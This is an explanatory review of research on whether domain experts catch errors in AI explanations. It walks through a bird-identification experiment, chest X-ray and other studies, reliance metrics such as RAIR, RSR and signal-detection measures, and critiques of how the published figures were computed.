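# How domain expertise and task complexity affect whether people catch errors in AI explanations

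## What is an AI explanation error, and how can we tell whether someone caught it?

AI systems that give advice, such as a species name for a photograph or a diagnosis for an X-ray, often give reasons for it. Researchers call these reasons explanations, and an explanation can be wrong even when the advice is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a bird identification experiment ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). The AI correctly named a Cerulean Warbler, but its explanation described a grey head, which Cerulean Warblers do not have. A birder who knows the species may well notice the error. Someone who has never heard of the bird has no reason to doubt the description, and comes away with the right name and a false idea of how to recognise it.

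With warblers, the mistake does little harm. It matters more in medicine, where safety arrangements often depend on a person to catch the machine's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes applications. People who know the subject seem the natural choice for that job, but it is hard to test whether they are better at it, mostly because a typical experiment records what people did with the advice, which is a poor guide to what they noticed about the reasons given for it.

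### What explanations look like

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the regions of an image that most influenced the AI's output. On a chest X-ray, it might highlight the lower left lung. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, which gives each pixel, word or time point a score for its contribution to the output (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*). The map doesn't show why a region should matter, so the viewer has to work that out.

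An example-based explanation is a set of past cases that the system treats as most similar to the new one. In the bird experiment, the software turned each photograph into a list of numbers and picked the three training photographs whose numbers were closest to those of the new photograph. Participants saw the three pictures without species labels, so they had to recognise the birds to check them.

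Written explanations give reasons in ordinary language. For a Magnolia Warbler, the bird software described a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head, all true of that species. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations of chest X-rays in *Fool Me Once?*, and they treat the step-by-step reasoning of large language models as the same kind of explanation.

### What can be wrong with them

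The grey head is a false statement about the case. Subject knowledge is well suited to revealing this sort of error, since a person either knows what the bird looks like or can look it up. Morrison and colleagues checked each sentence against the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird guide, but they used the guide's description of the species the AI had named. When the AI named the wrong species, a sentence could therefore pass as correct while describing a different bird from the one in the photograph. Kayser and colleagues instead had three experienced radiologists rate, on a seven-point scale, how much of the information in an explanation was clinically true, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

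An explanation can also fail to fit the advice it accompanies. For one photograph, the AI correctly answered "Nashville Warbler", but the three most similar pictures showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. These pictures don't support the answer, even though nothing in them is false. Noticing this takes subject knowledge too, though sometimes only a little. Three plainly different birds would look odd to anyone, but most people would miss the mismatch if all three photographs showed the same wrong warbler.

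Unfaithfulness is harder to detect. An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect what led the system to its advice, even if it is accurate and consistent with that advice. The X-ray software in *Fool Me Once?* first computes a finding, then generates a sentence from that finding and the image. The sentence might describe real signs of pneumonia that did not affect the classification, and medical training would not help a reader notice this. Baer and colleagues state that users cannot verify faithfulness. Engineers with access to the model can try, for instance by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes, but different tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

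Studies differ in what they mean by a "correct" explanation. Kayser and colleagues mean one that is factually true, while Baer and colleagues mean one that is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. Baer and colleagues gave 200 people artificial time-series charts, so that participants could not rely on subject knowledge, and varied how well the highlighted stretch matched the stretch that determined the AI's answer. The results provide evidence about whether people can learn how a model works, but little about whether a doctor would notice a false sentence.

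A faithful explanation of a faulty model can look like an explanation error. Suppose a saliency map highlights the hospital's lettering in the corner of an X-ray, and the classifier really did use the lettering. A radiologist would know at once that lettering is no evidence of pneumonia. But she couldn't tell whether the classifier had used it or the mapping method had highlighted the wrong area, because the map would look the same in both cases. Knowing that something is wrong may still be enough for her to decide whether to rely on the advice.

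One of the bird cases shows how unclear these distinctions can be. The AI called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three example pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. Morrison and colleagues count this as an incorrect explanation because the pictures do not match the advice. Yet for a birder who recognised the species in the pictures, they would have been the best clue on the screen that the AI was wrong.

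### Four combinations of advice and explanation

The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations. Participants in the bird experiment saw three photographs from each. Kayser and colleagues split their explanations into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half, and named the four combinations. Those names appear below, each with an X-ray example.

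| | Explanation mostly right | Explanation mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Convincing: the AI correctly finds pneumonia and gives well-rated reasons | Confusing: the AI correctly finds aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) and gives poorly rated reasons |
| Advice wrong | Misleading: the AI wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs and gives well-rated reasons | Revealing: the AI wrongly suggests a collapsed area of lung and gives poorly rated reasons |

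The names describe the effect on a reader who can judge the reasons, so a "revealing" explanation reveals nothing to someone who cannot tell that it is poor. In the "misleading" cell, being able to judge the reasons can make an error harder to catch. For example, an X-ray may show real shading that is compatible with bleeding but has another cause. A doctor who checks the statement about shading will find it true and have one more reason to accept a wrong diagnosis.

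The Cerulean Warbler example falls in the "confusing" cell, where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong. People who already have the right answer may not check the explanation closely, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. Morrison and colleagues argue that these errors can cause harm later, because novices who use these systems to learn may pick up false information about a species and apply it to the next bird they try to identify.

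### Who counts as an expert

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as birds or medicine. Task expertise is skill at the particular job. A radiologist and a family doctor both know medicine, but only the radiologist reads X-rays for a living. Knowledge of AI is separate from both and is the most likely to help people catch unfaithful explanations, though even a machine learning engineer would need access to the model itself.

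Kayser and colleagues aimed their study at doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and 85 people took part. They are experts compared with the public, but not compared with the three radiologists who graded the explanations. If such a group misses an error, their medical training was not enough to catch it, but a radiologist might have.

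Studies also differ in how they separate experts from non-experts. Morrison and colleagues tested their 136 participants on identifying six birds, some easy and some hard, and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into two groups by score. This produced 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Grouping by occupation would have given a different split. Only 45 participants worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment, so at least 38 of the 83 experts did not. Even the non-experts were not complete beginners, because the researchers tried to recruit people with some knowledge of birds. They did not ask participants what they knew about AI, although 26 worked mainly in engineering or technology.

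Studies also commonly define expertise by years of practice. One dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalyse counts doctors as experts if they have performed colonoscopies for at least five years. This measures exposure, but people can do a job for a long time without becoming good at it. For their own comparison of skill levels, Berger and colleagues ignored credentials and split people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. This comes closest to measuring the skill that matters, but the cut-offs depend on who took part. The top third of a weak group may be less accurate than the middle third of a strong one. Any method that puts skilled people in the novice group will tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so a small difference may reflect how people were sorted more than the effect of expertise.

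Most research on reliance does not face this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used lay people or online crowd workers.

### Answer, see the AI, answer again

In the standard experiment, a participant looks at the case alone and answers, then sees the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and answers again. The review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 experiments, 20 of which used some version of this design. The first answer shows what the person would have done without help. Without it, experimenters cannot distinguish a doctor who changed to a wrong diagnosis because of the AI's advice from one who would have made that diagnosis anyway. The X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues skipped this step and showed the advice from the start. Skipping it has some merit, because people who have just committed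 themselves to an answer may cling to it more than they would in ordinary work.

The experiment measures reliance, meaning what a person does with the advice. Reliance can differ from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes follow an adviser they distrust because they have no better source of information.

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, expressed these as two fractions that much later work has adopted. The fractions cover only the two kinds of case in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, because a person who already agrees with the AI has no choice to make.

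Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right.

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the person starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always chose well would score 1 on each. In an invented example, an expert and a novice each identify 40 birds, and the AI is right on 30 of them. Neither person changes an answer that matches the AI's, and when the person's first answer and the AI's are both wrong, the final answer is wrong too.

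| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Starts wrong while the AI is right | 10 | 20 |
| Switches to the right answer | 5 | 16 |
| RAIR | 5/10 = 0.50 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Starts right while the AI is wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Keeps the right answer | 7 | 1 |
| RSR | 7/8 = 0.88 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Right answers with the AI | 32 of 40 (80%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |

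With the AI's help, the expert scores 80%, higher than the expert alone (70%) or the AI alone (75%). Researchers call this complementary team performance, and Schemmer and colleagues use it to test whether reliance is appropriate. The novice gains far more, from 30% to 67.5%, but would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

That last point complicates the idea of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if a person cannot detect an AI's errors at all, and the AI is better on average than the person, always following it is the best policy available. A novice who accepts wrong advice may therefore have made a reasonable choice, or may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

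The novice's RSR also rests on only two birds, so it would have been 0 or 1 if one of them had gone the other way. People who know little seldom start out right, so there are usually few cases from which to calculate their RSR. An older way of counting over-reliance avoids this problem by including every wrong final answer after wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. On that count, the novice over-relied on 9 of 10 birds and the expert on 3 of 10, compared with 1 of 2 and 1 of 8 on the Schemmer count. Raees and Papangelis found the two approaches about equally common, with ten studies each, so "over-reliance" can mean quite different things in two papers.

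The AI's accuracy in these experiments also matters. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a classifier. The classifier was right 86% of the time overall, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. The bird experiment did the same, and the X-ray study set accuracy at 70%. Researchers need plenty of errors to study, but an AI that is right half the time is easy to beat, and people who see that many mistakes may become warier than they would be with a working product.

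### Why reliance is not detection

A person who rejects all advice keeps every right answer and scores a perfect RSR of 1 without having caught the AI's errors. We can tell because the other fraction is 0.

Someone who ignores the content of the advice and switches on a random 30% of disagreements will have, on average, an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70. The two add up to 1 whatever share the person switches on, so only a sum above 1 suggests that someone is separating good advice from bad.

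In the hotel experiment, people who saw advice without explanations gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 72%) and a wrong answer for right advice 30% of the time (a RAIR of 30%). They were almost as likely to switch when the advice was wrong as when it was right, although Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR to show that they could recognize wrong advice and rely on themselves to a high degree. With explanations, in the form of highlighted words, the figures were 31% and 39%. That looks more like telling right advice from wrong, but the rise in RAIR was only just significant, and the group still did no better with the AI than without it.

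Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, distinguishes these things more exactly. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI and have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. In this framework, each piece of advice strikes a person as more or less convincing, and the person accepts advice that is convincing enough to pass some threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong advice are in how convincing they seem to the person. Bias is a general leaning to accept or reject advice, given by where the threshold sits.

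Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. In the simplest version, which assumes two normal curves of equal width, sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive c means they lean toward rejecting advice, and a negative c means they lean toward accepting it. For disagreements, H is the RAIR and F is 1 minus the RSR.

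The invented expert accepted 50% of right advice and 12.5% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.15 and a c of 0.58. The novice accepted 80% and 50%, which gives a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42. If those rates held up over many more birds, the expert would be somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, but they would differ more in bias, with the expert leaning towards rejecting advice and the novice towards accepting it. Someone who looked only at their RSRs, 0.88 and 0.50, would attribute the whole gap to the expert being better at telling good advice from bad.

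Berger and colleagues provide the broadest data, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets that range from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people had a little ability to tell right advice from wrong and clearly favoured their own first answer. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to lower d′, so individuals are probably slightly better than this at telling the difference. Using their own model, Berger and colleagues also conclude that people discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and use too little advice overall.

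Explanations can change how readily people accept AI advice while seeming to improve their judgment. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw example-based explanations had a higher RAIR than those who saw feature-based ones, and a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. A greater willingness to accept the AI's advice would produce both changes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

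Even a high d′ for advice would not show whether anyone caught a wrong explanation. A person can beat chance without reading the reasons, by keeping the answers they feel sure of and taking the AI's answer when they are guessing. In the Cerulean Warbler example, a birder who recognised the bird from the start agrees with the AI, so the case drops out of both fractions, whether or not she noticed that the grey head was wrong. A less certain birder who started with another species might notice the error, conclude that the AI was confused, and reject the right answer. His RAIR goes down even though he caught the error, while a novice who noticed nothing and accepted the AI's answer scores better.

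Morrison and colleagues partly address this by calculating RAIR and RSR separately for right and wrong explanations. A difference between the two conditions shows that the quality of the explanation affected what people did, but not that they knew what was wrong. People may also catch an error without producing a difference, because they can spot a false detail and still sensibly keep the advice.

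The more direct method is to show people a mixture of right and wrong explanations, ask them to flag the wrong ones, and compare the share of wrong explanations flagged with the share of right ones flagged by mistake. The experimenter can then measure sensitivity and bias for the explanations themselves, and someone who flags everything earns no credit. Asking people to point to the false statement is stricter still, and useful because people can answer correctly without understanding why. When Baer and colleagues had participants predict an AI's decisions and then describe the pattern it used, some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern.

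## What happens when experienced birders and novices see wrong explanations?

When Morrison and colleagues planned their bird experiment, they knew of no earlier study that examined both expertise and wrong explanations. They measured reliance and did not ask participants to flag errors, so their evidence about detection is indirect.

### How the experiment worked

A six-bird test sorted the 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants earned credit for naming a bird's family as well as its species. Three of the birds were common, such as the Downy Woodpecker, and three were hard to identify, such as a female Hooded Warbler, which looks quite different from the male.

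Everyone then identified twelve more birds, all from groups such as warblers, wrens and sparrows. They answered once before seeing the AI's advice and explanation and again afterwards. The advice and the explanation could each be right or wrong, and each of the four combinations appeared with three photographs. Participants got no feedback between photographs, according to *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up analysis of what appear to be the same 136 people.

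Sixty-nine people were randomly assigned to read one-sentence descriptions, and 67 to see three example pictures. The wording was confident ("definitely", "clearly"), tentative ("might be", "appears to be") or neutral. Tone had no significant effect on what people did with the advice in either format, so the figures below are not broken down by tone.

### What each group did with the advice

The table gives the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI was right (RAIR), and the share of right first answers that they kept when the AI was wrong (RSR).

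| | RAIR, right explanation | RAIR, wrong explanation | RSR, right explanation | RSR, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, written | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Experts, pictures | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Non-experts, written | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Non-experts, pictures | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Knowing birds made a much bigger difference than seeing a correct explanation. Experts kept between 29% and 57% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, while non-experts gave up nearly all of theirs. Non-experts also accepted far more of the AI's correct advice. Most of this difference seems to come from how willing each group was to follow the AI at all.

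Neither group clearly reacted to errors in written explanations. Non-experts' RAIR was 0.89 with true descriptions and 0.86 with false ones (p = .68), which is unsurprising because someone who doesn't know the Cerulean Warbler cannot tell that the grey head is false.

The experts' results are more puzzling, because they knew enough to catch these mistakes. Yet they accepted correct advice slightly more often when the description was false, and the nine-point gap in their RSR could easily be due to chance (p = .41). Perhaps they did not read the descriptions closely, since an experienced birder can judge the photograph directly and has little need for a machine's description, especially a vague one. Morrison and colleagues concede that the descriptions were so short that many would fit several species. Some experts may also have noticed the grey head, ignored it, and kept a species name they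 had good reason to believe. The data can't separate these possibilities.

Morrison and colleagues report that correct written explanations raised RAIR more for non-experts than for experts (p = .05). But non-experts' average RAIR rose by only three points, while experts' fell by seven, so the difference comes mostly from the experts' unexpected decline.

Novices apparently missed false statements about plumage, but they do seem to respond to visible errors in pictures. They took right advice 91% of the time when the three pictures showed the species the AI had named, and 65% of the time when they did not (p = .01). In 90% of the mismatched cases, the three pictures did not all show the same species, which a person can see without knowing any of the birds' names.

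It was sensible for a novice who saw three unrelated birds to reject the AI's answer, but the AI was right, so the novice misidentified the bird. Experts showed a similar but weaker pattern, with RAIR falling from 0.56 to 0.40 (p = .10), although the regression estimates an effect close to zero for them.

### Why "right" pictures misled the experts

Surprisingly, when the AI was wrong, good explanations seem to have made experts more likely to abandon their right answers. Experts who saw right pictures kept only 29% of their right answers, while those who saw wrong pictures kept 57%, a significant difference (second row of the table).

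The definition of a right explanation accounts for much of the puzzle. Morrison and colleagues called a set of pictures right if all three showed the species the AI had named, even when the AI had named the wrong one. For example, if the photograph showed a Tennessee Warbler and the AI answered "Orange-crowned Warbler", a right explanation would be three pictures of Orange-crowned Warblers. An expert who had correctly written "Tennessee" would see three similar-looking birds that all supported the AI's answer instead of hers. This is the "misleading" combination from the X-ray study.

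Morrison and colleagues attribute the effect to consistency. Three matching pictures look like strong evidence, whereas three different ones suggest that the system is guessing. This is plausible but incomplete, because the pictures disagreed with each other in only 40% of the cases where both the advice and the explanation were wrong. In the other 60%, all three showed the same species, but not the one the AI had named. In the real Tennessee Warbler case, they showed the correct species. If many of the cases were like this, the experts' RSR of 0.57 partly reflects help from the pictures. Spitzer and colleagues add that a mismatch between the name and the pictures may be easier to see than a flaw in a written explanation, and may lead people to return to their own judgment.

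Differences between the photographs could also explain the result. The researchers ran the software, sorted its output, and chose ten cases for each combination and format, so right and wrong explanations came with different photographs. When the software's three nearest matches all belong to the wrong species, the bird in the photograph probably looks a lot like that species. Experts might have found the wrong name tempting even without seeing those matches. An experiment that paired the same photograph with right and wrong explanations could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the photograph.

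### The "deception of reliance" measure

To summarise how much wrong explanations change behaviour, Morrison and colleagues introduced a measure called deception of reliance, or DoR. It starts with two differences:

DoR(RAIR) = RAIR with right explanations − RAIR with wrong explanations

DoR(RSR) = RSR with right explanations − RSR with wrong explanations

A positive value means that people relied on the right source more often when the explanation was right. A negative value means that they did so more often when it was wrong. The overall score treats the two differences as the sides of a right-angled triangle and takes the length of the long side:

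DoR = √[DoR(RAIR)² + DoR(RSR)²]

For experts who saw pictures, the differences are 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16 and 0.29 − 0.57 = −0.28, so the score is √(0.16² + (−0.28)²) = 0.32. The score is 0.26 for non-experts with pictures, 0.11 for experts with written explanations and 0.06 for non-experts with written explanations. From these scores, Morrison and colleagues conclude that pictures deceive people more than text does.

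A high deception score doesn't necessarily mean that people were deceived. Squaring removes the sign, so the score of 0.32 combines a case where wrong pictures hurt the experts with one where they helped, and counts both as deception. A birder who spots every wrong explanation and trusts the advice less each time would also get a high score, because her behaviour would differ a great deal between the two conditions. A birder who never looked at the explanations would tend to score near 0.

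The measure shows how strongly people respond to whether an explanation is right, and a strong response may be a sign that they noticed the error. Because it can't fall below zero, random variation pushes it up. The two scores for written explanations are small enough that they may be due entirely to this variation.

### Who ended up with the right answer

Morrison and colleagues report that the AI improved non-experts' performance by 39.58% in the written group and 34.67% in the picture group. These figures are percentage points, not relative gains. The written group finished with 45.83% right, and subtracting 39.58 leaves 6.25%, exactly 21 of the group's 336 answers. If the gain were relative, the group would have started with about 110.3 right answers, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. The same check works for every group. It also settles which format each of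 the non-experts' figures belongs to, which two versions of the paper report in opposite ways.

| | First answers right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, written | 237 of 492 (48.2%) | 280 of 492 (56.9%) |
| Experts, pictures | 231 of 504 (45.8%) | 279 of 504 (55.4%) |
| Non-experts, written | 21 of 336 (6.3%) | 154 of 336 (45.8%) |
| Non-experts, pictures | 25 of 300 (8.3%) | 129 of 300 (43.0%) |

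The experts averaged 84% on the entry test but identified fewer than half of the main photographs correctly on their own. The entry test included three easy birds and gave credit for naming the bird's family. The main task was harder, and it left out information that birders normally use, such as the bird's location and habitat. So the experts were knowledgeable, but they were working near the limit of what they could identify from a photograph. An ornithologist looking at familiar local species might behave quite differently.

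Even so, with both right and wrong explanations, the experts' final accuracy was higher than their initial accuracy and the AI's 50%. Non-experts improved far more but ended just below 50%, roughly what they would have scored by copying the AI.

Non-experts were somewhat less accurate when the explanations were wrong. In the picture group, they got 49.3% right with correct explanations and 36.7% with wrong ones. In the written group, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%, a gap of only ten answers, which could be chance. The RAIR and RSR figures suggest that accuracy fell because wrong explanations made novices less likely to follow correct advice. Novices followed wrong advice nearly every time, whatever the explanation, so wrong explanations could hardly have made them follow it more often.

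The team behind a wildlife identification tool told Morrison and colleagues that some organisations already deal with this difference in expertise by having junior biologists match animals with the AI's help and then asking a senior colleague to review the result. The experiment gives some reason to expect the senior colleague to catch more errors when the AI's answer is wrong, but much less reason when the only mistake is a false detail in a written explanation.

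### Problems with the numbers

The RSR figures for non-experts are based on very few answers. Non-experts gave only 46 correct first answers in the whole experiment, and some of those do not count towards RSR because the AI was also right about the bird.

Non-experts who read wrong explanations had an RSR of 0.00, meaning none of them was recorded as keeping a right answer. This also made part of the statistical analysis unusable. Morrison and colleagues used a regression to test whether expertise changes the effect of wrong written explanations on RSR. Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually use the logarithm of the odds, which is minus infinity when something never happens, so the software returns huge, meaningless estimates. Several coefficients were between 13 and 17 in size, with standard errors of about 592 and p-values of .98. We therefore can't use the regression to determine whether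 experts and non-experts differ in how wrong written explanations affect their RSR. In a simpler model, experts had a higher RSR overall, and the gap is so wide that this conclusion is probably safe.

The two published RSR values for non-experts who saw pictures, 0.04 and 0.06, also can't be simple fractions of the group's answers. A fraction that rounds to 0.04 needs at least 23 right first answers, and one that rounds to 0.06 needs at least 16 more, but this group gave only 25 in total. The researchers must have averaged in some other way, perhaps person by person. If they counted people with no relevant birds as zeros, the non-experts' RSR is too low.

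The experts' RAIR and RSR figures have a similar problem. In all four expert conditions they add up to less than 1, which would mean that experts could not tell right advice from wrong, but this is inconsistent with their accuracy. In the written group, the AI was right on 246 photographs and the experts' first answers were right on 237, so the experts had only nine more chances to gain from the AI than to lose by it. Even with the highest RAIR and RSR in that row of the table, the group would have gained about four right answers, but it gained 43. Either the experts went on to identify dozens of birds that both they and the AI had first got wrong, or the published fractions are too low. The accuracy figures are more trustworthy because they convert exactly into whole numbers of answers, and they suggest that experts did use the advice with some judgment.

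The AI was also wrong unusually often. The bird classifier was right on 1,609 of the 1,864 images (86%) in the pool from which the researchers chose, but they selected cases to bring its accuracy down to 50%. An expert who often sticks to her own answer does well when the advice is right only half the time. If she kept the same habits, as the published fractions describe them, with a tool that was right 86% of the time, she would get about 65% right, assuming her errors and the tool's were unrelated. She would get 86% by copying the tool. In practice she might come to trust the better tool more, but participants in this experiment got no feedback that would show them how good the AI was.

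### Did anyone say they had noticed?

At the end of the study, Morrison and colleagues asked people when they would prefer confident, tentative or neutral wording. The most common theme, from 31 people, was that the wording should match the AI's confidence. Nine mentioned the correctness or quality of the explanations. One person who saw pictures wanted confident wording only "if the 'similar' photos were actually of the correct species". Another, who read descriptions, wanted more cautious wording when the text was generic enough to fit many birds.

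These remarks are the closest thing in the study to a record of someone catching a wrong explanation. The question was about tone, so people who noticed errors had no particular reason to mention them, and the count of nine is a poor estimate of how many people noticed.

### Do people who prefer words fare worse with wrong text?

Cognitive style might matter as well as expertise. Spitzer and colleagues looked at whether people prefer to take in information as words or as pictures. Participants rated ten statements about each preference, and the researchers split participants at the median for each, so a person could count as verbal, visual, both or neither.

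With written explanations, accuracy fell most among people who were verbal but not visual, from 63.5% of birds when the text was right to 51.0% when it was wrong. Among people who were visual but not verbal, it fell from 50.0% to 44.0%. It makes intuitive sense that wrong text would most reduce the accuracy of people who rely on text the most.

The evidence is thin, though. The verbal group's percentages correspond to 61 and 49 answers out of 96, which means the group had only 16 people. Spitzer and colleagues also report that, with right explanations, the experts in this group scored 60.7% and the non-experts 50%, but the group's overall score of 63.5% is higher than both. The 60.7% is probably a misprint for 69.7%, which would fit a group of eleven experts and five non-experts exactly.

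The regressions showed no significant evidence that cognitive style changes the effect of a wrong explanation on reliance or accuracy. Verbal style did change how the format affected accuracy (p = .044), but this was one of 18 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about one will often reach significance by chance. Spitzer and colleagues also warn that psychologists dispute whether cognitive style is a valid concept. In the same data, expertise had a clear effect on both RSR and final accuracy.

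### What birders want explanations for

Outside the laboratory, birders can use Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads that identifies birds from photographs or sound recordings. Users can add the place and season, and the app lists likely species with sample photographs and sounds. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users for about an hour each. Seven knew little or nothing about birds, and seven had birded for more than a few years or did bird-related work. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they mocked up four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar examples, and two kinds that point to parts of the bird.

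Users preferred the explanations that pointed to parts, because these resembled the way people explain an identification to each other. They planned to use explanations to decide when to trust the app, get better at identifying birds without it, take photographs that it could handle more easily, and send useful feedback to the developers. Everyone wanted information that would help them get better results from the app, but people with a strong interest in birds or a background in AI also wanted to know more about the system.

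These are intentions, and the people who most want to learn from an explanation may be the least able to check it. Kim and colleagues also point out that ordinary use differs greatly from most laboratory studies of explanations, in which researchers typically gave crowd workers a simple task, such as choosing between two answers, and decided in advance how they should use the explanation. A Merlin user who doubts a result can play the sample song, or take another picture once the bird turns around.

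## Why does knowing the subject help a person spot an error?

In the bird experiment, people who knew birds kept far more of their right answers than novices did, but the experiment was not designed to show why. Someone who knows a subject may see differences that other people miss, have their own answer to compare with the AI's, notice its mistakes as they add up, or know which features should count. There is experimental evidence on each of these mechanisms, but most of the experiments test whether people catch wrong advice rather than wrong explanations, because few researchers have varied the explanation separately from the advice.

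### Seeing how much a class varies

Ford and Keane (2022) argue in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* that expertise includes a sense of how far members of a class can vary before they belong to another one. For example, anyone who grew up with Arabic numerals accepts a 2 with or without a loop at the bottom, but knows that closing the upper loop would make it an 8. Ford and Keane had 96 English speakers judge a classifier's readings of handwritten Arabic numerals and of numerals in Kannada, an Indian script.

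Before each set, participants saw a standard version of every numeral with its label. They then saw handwritten symbols one at a time, each with the classifier's answer and, as an explanation, three similar images from its training data. They rated how correct each answer was. The classifier was about 96% accurate on both scripts, but Ford and Keane chose the items so that 9 of the 21 answers in each script were wrong.

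Participants identified 77% of the errors on Arabic numerals but only 43% of those on Kannada numerals. The published totals suggest that these percentages leave out neutral ratings, in which case people accepted 57% of the Kannada errors. They also accepted nearly all the right answers on Arabic numerals and 90% of those on Kannada. Sensitivity (d′) therefore drops from about 3.4 to 1.1, while bias (c) changes much less, from about −1.0 to −0.7. Familiarity clearly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones here, whereas much of the gap between experts and novices in the bird experiment seemed to come from how willing each group was to follow the AI. The same people judged both scripts, so differences in personality or in knowledge of AI can't explain the result. They also spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they didn't rush the unfamiliar symbols.

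This kind of skill seems specific to the subject. Ford and Keane cite work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces.

The example images did not seem to make up for the missing knowledge. Participants rated them slightly more helpful on Kannada errors (3.71 out of 5) than on Arabic ones (3.49), although they missed far more of the Kannada errors. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people identify errors in the unfamiliar script. But everyone saw examples, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that compared people who saw examples with people who didn't, but only for Arabic numerals. Those who saw examples still recognised the classifier's errors as errors,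 but rated them as less wrong than the other group did.

Examples can help lay people in other tasks. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* compared three kinds of explanation in a mushroom-picking task with 501 participants, and found that similar pictures improved people's decisions the most. The results may differ because pictures are more useful to beginners when the classes look clearly different from each other.

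### Having an answer of one's own

A doctor who has already read an X-ray can notice that the AI disagrees with her, but someone who can't read X-rays has no answer of his own to compare with the AI's, however carefully he studies that answer.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested a version of this idea with job applications. They gave 218 people the CVs of six applicants for an insurance and finance job and an algorithm's suitability score for each. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Participants rated each applicant themselves and reported whether the score was what they had expected.

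The wrong scores surprised people more. In the statistical analysis, this surprise accounted for all of the drop in trust and part of the gap between people's own ratings and the algorithm's scores. This fits the idea that people catch errors by comparing the AI's answer with their own, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control what people expected. Someone who already distrusted a score might have called it unexpected.

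Recruiting experience, which 88 of the participants had, made no significant difference. Perhaps reading a CV is easy enough that most adults can judge one reasonably well. If so, a person needs only enough knowledge to reach an answer independently in order to spot an error, and some tasks don't require much.

People who know a subject can also compare an AI's reasoning with their own. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) had domain experts make predictions and let them hand any task over to an AI. Some of the experts first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. This group became better at judging their own ability, and so at deciding what to hand over, mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from theirs. A novice with no settled way of making the prediction could hardly notice such a difference. However,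 the experiments measured how well people delegated, and the researchers did not plant errors in the explanations.

### Noticing mistakes as they add up

People who can recognise individual errors can also learn how often a system makes them. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) studied this with photographs of insects and other arthropods. They analysed data from 111 people, comparing an experienced group, who had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, with novices who knew little or nothing about the subject.

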